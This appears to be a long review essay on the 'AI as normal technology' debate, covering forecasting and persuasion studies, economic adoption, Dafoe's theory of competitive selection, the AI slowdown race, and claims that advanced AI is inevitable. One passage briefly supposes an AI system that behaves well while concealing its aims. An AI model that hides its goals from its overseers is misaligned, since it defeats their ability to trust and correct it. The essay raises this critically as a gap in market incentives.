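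In July 2026, Narayanan wrote in the outline of his keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". This further condition makes his position more careful than the original essay, but many of his critics expect a discontinuity.

### The critics

The most prominent reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*. In "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), he treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, as central, and is surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mention it. They answer in their guide that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation and slow institutions. They also thought researchers were nowhere close to such self-improvement,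 and conceded in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens.

Later evidence counts against the second part of that answer. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. An AI company is also an unusually easy place to adopt AI. Its staff know the tools, its work is mostly on computers, and it needs no outside regulator's permission to change how it writes code. The first part is still reasonable, because hospitals do not reorganise any faster when models improve.

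Alexander and his opponents also misunderstood each other about human limits. He argued that there is no reason evolution on the African savanna would have produced the best possible forecasters, so AI should be able to surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had always meant trained people with good data and tools, whose performance improves as the tools do, rather than unaided brains.

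In 2026 *AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, repeated many of Alexander's points with a year's new evidence. It attributed the popularity of the "normal technology" essay mainly to people wishing it were true. That may be so, but people's motives for believing the essay are not evidence about AI, and one could as easily say that some people predict catastrophe because they enjoy it.

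theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will come to do everything a human can do, but better. If it will, no jobs will be left for people, and if it won't, some will. The blogger expects that it will, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and then train a model on the recordings. This is a good challenge to the prediction that humans will keep working as supervisors, since supervision is also a task that somebody could record. It is a weaker challenge on timing. A machine may be able to do a job for years before the law allows it to, or before customers accept it.

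Other critics object to the word "normal". Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity feels fairly abnormal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the word is wrong if AI will gradually become able to substitute for people in much of what they do. The education writer Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, questions the rhetoric of calling AI normal. Narayanan and Kapoor say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have made clear that they were offering an alternative to talk of superintelligence.

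Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can find a middle position between their view and that of *AI 2027*, because the two rest on different ideas of cause and effect. But they say they agree with Kokotajlo's group on many points, and in September 2025 the two sides were preparing a joint statement on those points, organised by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Narayanan and Kapoor care more about finding policies that both sides can support than about shared beliefs, though they warn that even the easy policies will be hard to put into practice.

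### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence to decide between the two worldviews, so in 2025 they made two fairly definite predictions. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that the best forecasters are already close to that limit.

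By late 2026 the best AI systems had caught up with very good human forecasters. The ForecastBench test compares AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction. In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One also ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about unusual events.

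The human side of this comparison was out of date, since the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated how they would have done since. The forecasting firm Good Judgment objected strongly in *Not So Fast*, which says the superforecasters "left the track two years ago".

A live contest avoided this problem. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months.

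The prediction was that AI would not pull clearly ahead, so parity doesn't refute it. Alexander, who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote while the contest was under way that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. If AI stops improving near the level of the best humans, that would suggest that those humans really are close to the limit. If it keeps improving past that level, he thinks people should worry that it will do the same in other skills.

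The guide's explanation also made the prediction harder to test. The original essay compared AI with people using "simple automated tools", while the guide says that progress in AI can improve both sides of the comparison. A human team that may consult the best AI forecaster can always match it by copying its answer. An informative test would have to measure whether the people forecast better than the AI alone.

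AI systems are less advanced at conditional forecasting, the skill policymakers most need, which involves estimating how adopting a policy would change the chance of a bad outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a later post on Alexander's blog, says that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that experts still believed them to be worse than top superforecasters. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave it only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one.

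### Persuasion

The other prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. AI now beats experts at persuasion in general. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had voted on which issues to argue and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000.

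The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap slightly. The debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

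This result only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI seems to have won by supplying more information faster, not through some uncanny power over the human mind. But they had argued that human slowness is irrelevant to most real tasks, and here it accounted for the AI's whole advantage. They did say it was unclear how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience in persuasion. If typing speed is one of those, almost no experiment of this kind could refute their prediction. It would also matter little to a voter who changed her mind whether the AI was wiser than a human canvasser or only faster.

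Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, so those experiments do not test the part about self-interest. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this kind of evidence in advance because people often give to charity of their own accord. Their exclusion is fair, since a donor may have discovered a cause she cares about.

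The other studies of behaviour have conflicting results. In two experiments with 14,779 people, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI led people to sign real petitions and give money. But its effect on what people believed showed no correlation with its effect on what they did, so AI's success in changing opinions may be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found no effect on behaviour. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, and talking it over with ChatGPT or another person did not change their decisions. The difference could be because giving advice may not involve trying to persuade anyone.

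The closest test of the prediction is a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a human or an AI tried to steer them, sometimes towards wrong ones, so anyone who followed bad advice lost money. But this tests whether AI can deceive people about where their interest lies. Getting people to give up something they know they want is harder and closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, so their prediction about self-interest remains largely untested. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, adds that turning an ability to persuade into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

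### Adoption

The evidence on work fits the normal technology view much better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that downloads had not risen to match. Writing code was only one step in making software that people want, and the other steps did not speed up nearly as much. The pattern resembles that of the dynamo, even though the software industry ought to find AI unusually easy to adopt.

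The American economy as a whole shows no leap either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 percent in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to historians that month, called the way people are taking up generative AI so normal that it is boring. A national average can hide large changes in a few industries, though, and growth would also be low if AI turned out to be less useful than electricity. The figures are stronger evidence against an economic explosion in 2026 than for Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why there wasn't one.

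Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a person can accept one and doubt the other. Slow adoption gives regulators time to deal with harms that grow with use, such as lost jobs. It gives less protection against a system that could do great damage from a single company's computers without first spreading through the economy.

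## How competition narrows choice without any machine agency

Narayanan and Kapoor think people have a good deal of collective control over how they use AI. But firms and governments watch their rivals when they decide, and a rival's decision can put those that are cautious at a disadvantage. In a 2015 article, Allan Dafoe based a theory of technological determinism on this kind of pressure. The theory, which he called military-economic adaptationism, holds that competition selects for societies that adopt powerful technologies, which narrows everyone's choices. It applies to muskets and power stations as well as to AI, because the pressure comes from other people.

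### How the theory works

The theory has three conditions. Societies must differ in their technologies and in how they organise themselves to use them. Some of these differences must help a society win wars or grow rich. The successful arrangements must also last and spread, because the winners conquer or outgrow their neighbours or because the neighbours copy them. Biologists explain evolution similarly, except that a society can observe others and change its own traits.

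When all three conditions hold, one society's decision can constrain all the others. Suppose several kingdoms learn of an expensive new weapon, and all of them would be better off if nobody bought it. One buys it and starts taking land from the rest, who must then buy it too or keep losing land. After a few generations, every surviving kingdom has the weapon, though only the first buyer had much choice.

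In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe used this argument to answer Lynn White's remark that a new device merely opens a door. He agreed but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". White's own example fits Dafoe's argument fairly well, since the Anglo-Saxons ignored the stirrup and lost their kingdom to an army with cavalry, although a single battle is weak evidence.

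Competition can take history in a direction few people would have chosen. Dafoe mentions the spread of farming, which probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. Farming societies spread anyway, presumably because they could feed more people, and so more soldiers, from the same land. He concludes that the system sometimes works against people's efforts, so history is not simply the sum of what everyone tries to bring about.

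This also implies that a group's freedom depends on how much it needs from outsiders. Dafoe describes layers of selection, with psychology and other local influences at the bottom, then culture, then military and economic competition, and the natural environment at the top. A few friends can invent a new kind of art to please themselves, but to spread it to every city they will need money and must avoid making powerful enemies. Even a civilisation that beats all its rivals can fail if it exhausts its land.

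This leaves individuals some influence. Dafoe left the research centre he had founded and joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety and governance, partly because he thinks that at pivotal moments much depends on who is present. His reason suggests that he does not think competition settles everything.

Societies often adapt before anyone attacks them. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection" and compares it to aircraft design, in which engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash. A government that foresees defeat can similarly reform its army or industry in time to prevent it, so competition can shape even a country that has been at peace for a century.

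Vicarious selection also makes the theory harder to check. Wars are rare, so a historian who studies one ministry closely will mostly find officials talking about profit or national greatness. Dafoe admits that one could equally well say these ideologies drove the officials' behaviour and competition had nothing to do with it.

### A worked example

A short calculation shows how far a modest advantage can go. Suppose the adopters of some technology start with 1 percent of the world's wealth and grow by 5 percent a year, while the abstainers start with 99 percent and grow by 2 percent. After t years, the ratio of the adopters' wealth to the abstainers' is:

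(0.01 / 0.99) × (1.05 / 1.02)<sup>t</sup>

The adopters have half of all wealth when this ratio reaches 1, which happens at t = ln 99 / ln(1.05 / 1.02), or after about 158 years. If their wealth grows by 10 percent a year instead of 5, it takes about 61 years. The table gives their share of the world's wealth.

| Years | Adopters grow 5% | Adopters grow 10% | A rule holds adopters to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
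| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 4% | 31% | 1% |
| 100 | 15% | 95% | 1% |
| 150 | 44% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 200 | 77% | over 99.9% | 1% |

With adopters growing at 5 percent, very little seems to happen for the first fifty years. An observer in year 50 could reasonably conclude the technology had failed to catch on.

The abstainers never get poorer, and their wealth grows about 23-fold in the 158 years the adopters take to catch up. A society that cared only about its standard of living would have little reason to worry. It would have more reason if the adopters might spend their wealth on an army or outbid it for land and oil.

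If a rule removes the advantage, for instance by taxing the adopters until they too grow at 2 percent, the shares do not change. A partly effective rule can still cause a long delay. If it halves the advantage, so that adopters grow at 3.5 percent, the shares do not become equal until about year 315.

The calculation assumes that nobody switches between adopting and abstaining. In practice, abstainers would notice the adopters' success and adopt the technology too, which would spread it faster. The calculation also assumes that adopters would grow just as quickly without the abstainers, which matters when one side learns from the other. It doesn't require the technology to have goals, because the technology only raises the adopters' growth rate.

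### Japan kept its guns

For historical evidence, Dafoe looked for a society that had defied competition for a long time, and chose Tokugawa Japan, with its supposed two centuries without guns. When Commodore Perry arrived in 1853, his steamships moved upwind without sails. Perry demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal if they wanted a future bombardment to stop. He said he would return in a year with more ships.

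About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The new government sent people abroad to collect books on every industrial art. Dafoe likes the case because the ships and cannon clearly forced the change, whereas countries usually copy powerful neighbours out of admiration as well as fear. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would never have had two centuries of isolation.

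The story that Japan gave up guns is mostly wrong. Its best-known source is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, who claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. According to Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018), Japanese historians have dismissed this claim as unsupported by the archives. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, for example, villagers owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 and warriors only 200.

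Villagers used these guns mainly against boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. The government restricted owning weapons less than carrying them, especially swords, which marked a man as a warrior. Villages controlled their own guns closely. Enomoto describes one that refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other, which held through most of the period's uprisings.

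The Tokugawa government restricted gunmaking, and output at the main workshops fell sharply by the end of the seventeenth century. Japan kept its guns but largely stopped improving them. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, which was more advanced than their matchlocks, by the 1640s but did not adopt it. They had little need for better guns because Japan had no foreign wars and almost no civil wars after 1638, and matchlocks were good enough for scaring deer.

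This corrected history removes the most striking part of Dafoe's story, that a government made its people forget a weapon. It still fits his theory, which predicts that military technology will stagnate when nobody is competing. But the Tokugawa rulers achieved the peace by political means. They kept the lords' families in the capital as hostages, made the lords pay for constant journeys there, and limited their access to arms. In the terms of the growth example, they enforced a rule that removed the advantage of rearming. The rule worked among the lords for over two centuries, but the Tokugawa could not enforce it on the United States Navy.

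### Britain's small power stations

Dafoe takes his British case from the historian Thomas Hughes. In the early decades of electricity, Britain relied on many small local systems, which Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy because local authorities could control them. Large connected systems were cheaper to run, but Britain accepted the extra cost until a war made it excessive, and then moved towards a national grid. Dafoe's 2015 article places this change around the First World War. In the interview he said the Second, but the earlier date must be right, because in 1926 Parliament set up the board that built the grid.

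Economic and military pressure worked together in this case. Britain could tolerate an inefficient electricity supply in peacetime, but in wartime it needed the coal being wasted and the generators sitting idle. These pressures pushed Britain toward a grid without an enemy having to conquer the country and impose one.

Competition favoured a large system but did not settle who should own it, and Britain gave the grid to a public board. People who had valued local control lost it, but they did not have to accept a private monopoly in its place. A claim that competition forced a change should therefore specify which features of the result it forced.

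### Ten thousand years of weapons

Two cases can illustrate a mechanism but cannot show that it is common. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied a far larger sample from Seshat, a database of world history. They chose 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres across, and recorded which societies occupied each area at the turn of every century. The sample covered 373 societies, from independent villages to empires, over almost 10,000 years up to the Industrial Revolution.

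For each society, the researchers recorded which of 46 military technologies it used, including metals, bows, armour, animals and fortifications. They combined these into one score, then tested which facts about one century best predicted the score in the next.

A society's earlier score strongly predicted its later one, as did the size of the world's population. Societies also scored higher if they lay near the Silk Routes across Eurasia, if iron and cavalry had reached them, or if they spoke a language related to that of a well-armed society. Farm yields had a weaker effect. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes, iron and cavalry, and farm yields together explained more than 70 percent of the variation, even without earlier scores.

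The weapons a society had depended mainly on the network it belonged to. Neither its own size nor the sophistication of its institutions had any detectable effect, though Turchin and colleagues had expected large societies with sophisticated governments to be ahead because they had more people and money for weapons. The Arabian Peninsula, for example, had only small-scale societies in the early first millennium, yet around 300 CE it adopted much of the military technology found elsewhere in Eurasia, as Persian and Roman trade drew it into that network.

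This is roughly what Dafoe would predict, and it supports an autonomy claim about single societies. A ruler in 500 BCE had little influence over which weapons would be standard two centuries later. But the study did not measure how willing rulers were to adopt a weapon, so it doesn't show that none could refuse. The data were recorded only once a century, so a refusal that lasted sixty years might not appear.

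Turchin and colleagues did not measure competition directly and leave that to future research. Societies near the Silk Routes may have had better weapons because merchants brought news of them sooner. World population might matter only because more people means more inventors. In a model associated with the economist Michael Kremer, technology grows in proportion to the population multiplied by the existing stock of technology, and war is not a factor.

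Being near well-armed societies did not help predict a society's score either, which is a problem for a theory about dangerous neighbours. Turchin and colleagues answer that iron and cavalry had such strong effects because these set off arms races. That is plausible, but they call their causal conclusions provisional. They also could not distinguish societies that adopted a weapon from those whose conquerors brought it. Both would count as selection in Dafoe's theory, despite the great difference for the people living there.

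### Rules, peace and hindsight

Military-economic adaptationism applies less strongly to economic life than to war, because people set some of the rules of economic competition. Factories that employed children used to have lower costs than those that didn't. Once a parliament bans child labour and inspectors enforce the ban, factories have to compete in other ways. Laws on licensing, liability, patents and pollution also affect which firms win. But these laws usually apply only within a country's borders, so a firm that obeys them can still lose to a foreign firm that doesn't have to.

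Dafoe said military competition has also declined a lot in the modern era, and that the world shares much more of a common culture than it did 300 years ago. Wiblin pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe replied that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still strongly influence politics in almost every country.

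That reply concerns what people fear, and their fears can be mistaken. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, notes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and that military historians can adopt the same view without stating it. If leaders overrate a weapon, they will adapt to a pressure that barely exists. They may not discover the mistake for decades, because a government can't easily test its theory of its rivals the way an engineer tests a theory of flight in a wind tunnel.

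The theory can also fit almost any outcome in hindsight. If a country adopts a technology, competition forced it to. If it refuses the technology and survives, competition must have been weak. If it adopts the technology with no enemy in sight, the explanation is vicarious selection. To be testable, the theory needs a measure of competitive pressure that doesn't depend on the outcome. A researcher could rate how exposed several countries are to invasion or trade, predict which will adopt first, and check. Turchin and colleagues come closest to this, but even they had to use distance from trade routes as a proxy.

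### The AI race

Such pressure can now be observed in AI. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate of advance so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. His plan, as Kumari (2026) describes it in *AI slow down*, has three parts: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global coordination.

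The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) calls the companies' statements new commitments. But a company that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to those that don't. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains why competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Like the kingdoms with the expensive weapon, each company might prefer a slower race but has reason not to be the only one to slow down.

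Their behaviour has other possible explanations. An executive may call for restraint because it sounds responsible, without wanting to slow down. A company in the lead would also benefit from an agreement that preserved everyone's position. One test would be which companies accept a binding rule that applies to all of them, since that would remove the excuse that a rival would take advantage.

Competition can also promote safety. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AI assistants have to be fairly safe and obedient to sell, so companies would eventually have developed many of today's methods for training them even if nobody had worried about catastrophe. He guessed that this might have taken two years longer without safety researchers. But customers reward only the kinds of safety they can see. A system that behaved well while concealing its aims would sell as well as an honest one, so the market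 gives companies less reason to work out in advance how to prevent such concealment.

Rivalry between countries also limits how much companies can slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China. He argued that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than that lead. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and opposed slowing down.

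*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that other American officials made similar arguments that month. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for their products but thought it important to stay ahead. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed saw both the calls to slow down and the calls to press on as ways of containing China. This view serves a state newspaper's interests, but it shows how one country's precautions can look like a threat to the other.

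All this fits Dafoe's theory, but almost all of it is vicarious. No great power has yet lost a war or its wealth because it lacked a better AI model. Governments are reacting to forecasts of what a rival might do, and those forecasts may be inaccurate.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a bigger lead was always better. Chinese models had consistently trailed in evaluations over the previous year, yet commentators kept saying that China was catching up or might be winning. Qian thinks they often mistook China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. If no lead is ever large enough, the argument that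 the United States must get ahead first can always be used against regulating the speed of AI development.

Slowing down may also hurt the United States less than Amodei feared. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they can train on the outputs of American models, use efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, and pick up ideas from published research. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of this help.

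The growth example assumed that adopters would do equally well without the abstainers. According to ChinaTalk, that assumption fails for AI because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. If American companies delayed the release of each new model by six months for safety testing, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to copy it, so the real gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead more, but probably would not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk. These are estimates about a policy that nobody has tried, and Chinese companies might respond by finding more chips or developing better methods.

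If Qian and ChinaTalk are right, the United States has more freedom to slow down than its leaders believe. Competition would still keep it from slowing down indefinitely on its own, but fear would explain its refusal to slow down at all. Dafoe's theory would be hard to defend if American companies, without an agreement, slowed down by much more than their lead allowed and suffered no loss. If they kept racing with a lead that everyone knew to be large and secure, ideology or the desire for profit would explain their behaviour better than his theory.

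### No goals required

None of this depends on AI agency. Arms races over iron weapons could reshape societies even though iron had no goals. AI companies would face much the same pressure if their products were passive tools, as long as those tools made their owners richer or stronger. AI agency could increase the pressure, because a system that works for days without supervision may be worth more than one that needs constant instructions. In the growth example, this would raise the adopters' growth rate without changing the rest of the calculation.

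Competition could therefore produce a disaster even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Dafoe imagines a world that has solved alignment but has no global coordination, in which great powers build obedient systems and use them against one another. He also imagines a world with only partial control over its AI but good coordination among governments, which could use AI where it was safe and hold back where it was not. Although he works on AI safety, Dafoe thinks the coordinated world might do better.

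Speed makes the military case worse. In 2010, American share prices collapsed because trading programs reacted to one another. Each program followed rules that made sense in normal conditions, and none of the owners wanted a crash. The exchanges stopped trading and cancelled some of the sales. Paul Scharre, who writes about AI in warfare, worries about a similar "flash escalation" between armed forces. Missile strikes, unlike share sales, can't be cancelled afterwards. Yet a commander who insists on reviewing every decision may lose to one who doesn't, so each side has a reason to remove the person who could stop the fighting.

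## Is advanced AI inevitable? Convergent invention and the record of restraint

Dafoe thinks competition narrows people's choices about technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, think it leaves almost none. *The future of AI is already written* (2025) states the autonomy claim unusually plainly. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers only delay the water. The founders expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now.

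The same three people wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, so they accept a strong autonomy claim but reject MIRI's case for catastrophe. The AI they have in mind could do whole jobs without supervision, but their argument doesn't require it to have aims of its own. They argue that employers would adopt it because it would be more productive than people.

They argue that technology develops in a fixed order, so separate inventors and societies arrive at the same inventions, and that no country can go without a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They consider full automation such a technology, and conclude that the only real choice is whether to speed it up or wait for others to build it.

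The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize and "help accelerate the inevitable", so the founders gain if engineers believe them. Their main critic, Luke Drago, compares them in *Technocalvinism* to John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born which of them to save. Drago also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that would work for individual users instead of replacing them.

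Drago thinks the job advertisement undermines the claim of inevitability, because nobody needs to work for something that is bound to happen. He makes the same objection to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one. G. A. Cohen's remark about Marx, that an outcome can be inevitable because of what people are bound to do, answers this objection. But on that reading full automation depends on engineers continuing to build it, so Mechanize has to show that nothing could make enough of them stop.

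### Separate inventors, the same invention

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the American patent office describing almost identical telephones. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues use such cases to argue that technologies appear almost by themselves once the conditions are right.

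Sociologists have collected these coincidences for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in 1922, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether it wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (*Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining.

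A list of coincidences can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews research that tried to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Since a scientist is on average halfway through a project, Clancy roughly doubles this to about 2.5 percent to estimate the risk over a whole project. In structural biology, more than one team worked independently on 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Only about 0.02 percent of applications to the American patent office were involved in formal disputes over who invented something first.

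Clancy then estimates how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if its discoverer gave up. If the chance of that is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody publishes it in twenty years is between 0.97<sup>20</sup> and 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 54 to 67 percent. At 10 percent a year, it falls to 0.9<sup>20</sup>, about 12 percent. Important ideas probably have the higher rate because they attract more people. In one study, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that after the loss of almost any discoverer, others would eventually make the major discoveries in science and technology, though many minor ones would be lost.

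The engineer Brian Potter found much higher rates among famous inventions. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list. At least two people had independently described or attempted 105 of them, and in 72 cases more than one had succeeded or come close. Independence was often hard to judge, but Potter tried to exclude cases like that of Thomas Hancock, who worked out how to vulcanise rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

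Barnett and colleagues are right that advanced AI does not depend on any one company. Many well-funded companies want to build it, and if one closed, the others would carry on. But cases where several people independently invented the same thing show only that no single inventor was essential. In most of the recorded cases, nobody was trying to stop all the inventors at once, so they are poor evidence about what would happen if governments tried to stop every AI developer.

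Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Governments and employers influence the second condition through money, laws and careers. Clancy reports that when the First World War divided the world's scientists, citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. After the Cold War, a Soviet mathematician helped the American Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

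Potter has also studied how long inventions take to appear once they are possible. (Roughly) Daily reproduces much of his 2026 essay, for which he asked the AI model Claude to estimate the dates for 166 major inventions. Ninety percent of them appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward to make, including all 60 invented after 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives the example of the aeroplane, which was impossible until engines became light and powerful enough in about 1880. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Medical inventions took longest, perhaps because trial and error is dangerous. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu crippled his mother and blinded his wife while perfecting the dose of an anaesthetic.

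The dates are an AI's estimates, and Potter does not vouch for their accuracy. His list also includes only things that people did invent, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to prove inevitability. Any inventions that people had refused to develop would be missing from it, however many there were.

### Wheels without carts

Barnett and colleagues also compare whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigation, currency, street grids, a nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem facing a society often has only one efficient solution.

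Drago replies that the Aztecs had wheels on children's toys but no carts. He rejects the usual explanation, that they had no suitable animals to pull them, because people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never hitched them to carts. He adds that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia, and that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state.

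These cases refute a strict law of convergence, but they are weaker evidence that a society can deliberately refuse an invention. There is no record of the Aztecs considering carts and rejecting them, and the Romans' successors lost Roman concrete unintentionally. The Aztecs also fell to invaders with ships, steel and guns. Drago's examples therefore count against the first premise of the Mechanize argument, that everyone invents the same things, but not against its second, about competition.

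Drago expects the reply that the cart, the state and good concrete all spread eventually. He says this reply makes the theory impossible to disprove, because no date would ever be late enough to count against it. He also points out that the spread of a technology is different from its invention. If the Romans had never made their concrete, nobody today would know it was missing.

### Refusing a valuable technology

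Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power. They say this was easy because coal, gas and rivers can also supply electricity at a similar price, and that the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They list other failures of control. Catholic monarchs censored printers but failed to check Protestantism, smugglers evaded Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and in the 1990s encryption software spread worldwide despite American restrictions. In all three cases, though, governments were trying to contain something that already existed and was fairly easy to copy, which is a different task than stopping anyone from building a new and very expensive system.

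Drago's complaint about falsifiability is stronger here. If people give up a technology, Mechanize can always say that it must not have been decisive. Dafoe's theory of competition has the same problem, and the remedy is similar, which is to judge how valuable a technology seemed before anyone knew whether people would give it up.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, describes technologies that people abandoned although many at the time thought them promising or even inevitable. The United States dropped plans for nuclear-powered aircraft, and the Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. His list also includes a ten-year AI programme to build "machines that think", which the American defence research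 agency DARPA ended in the early 1990s.

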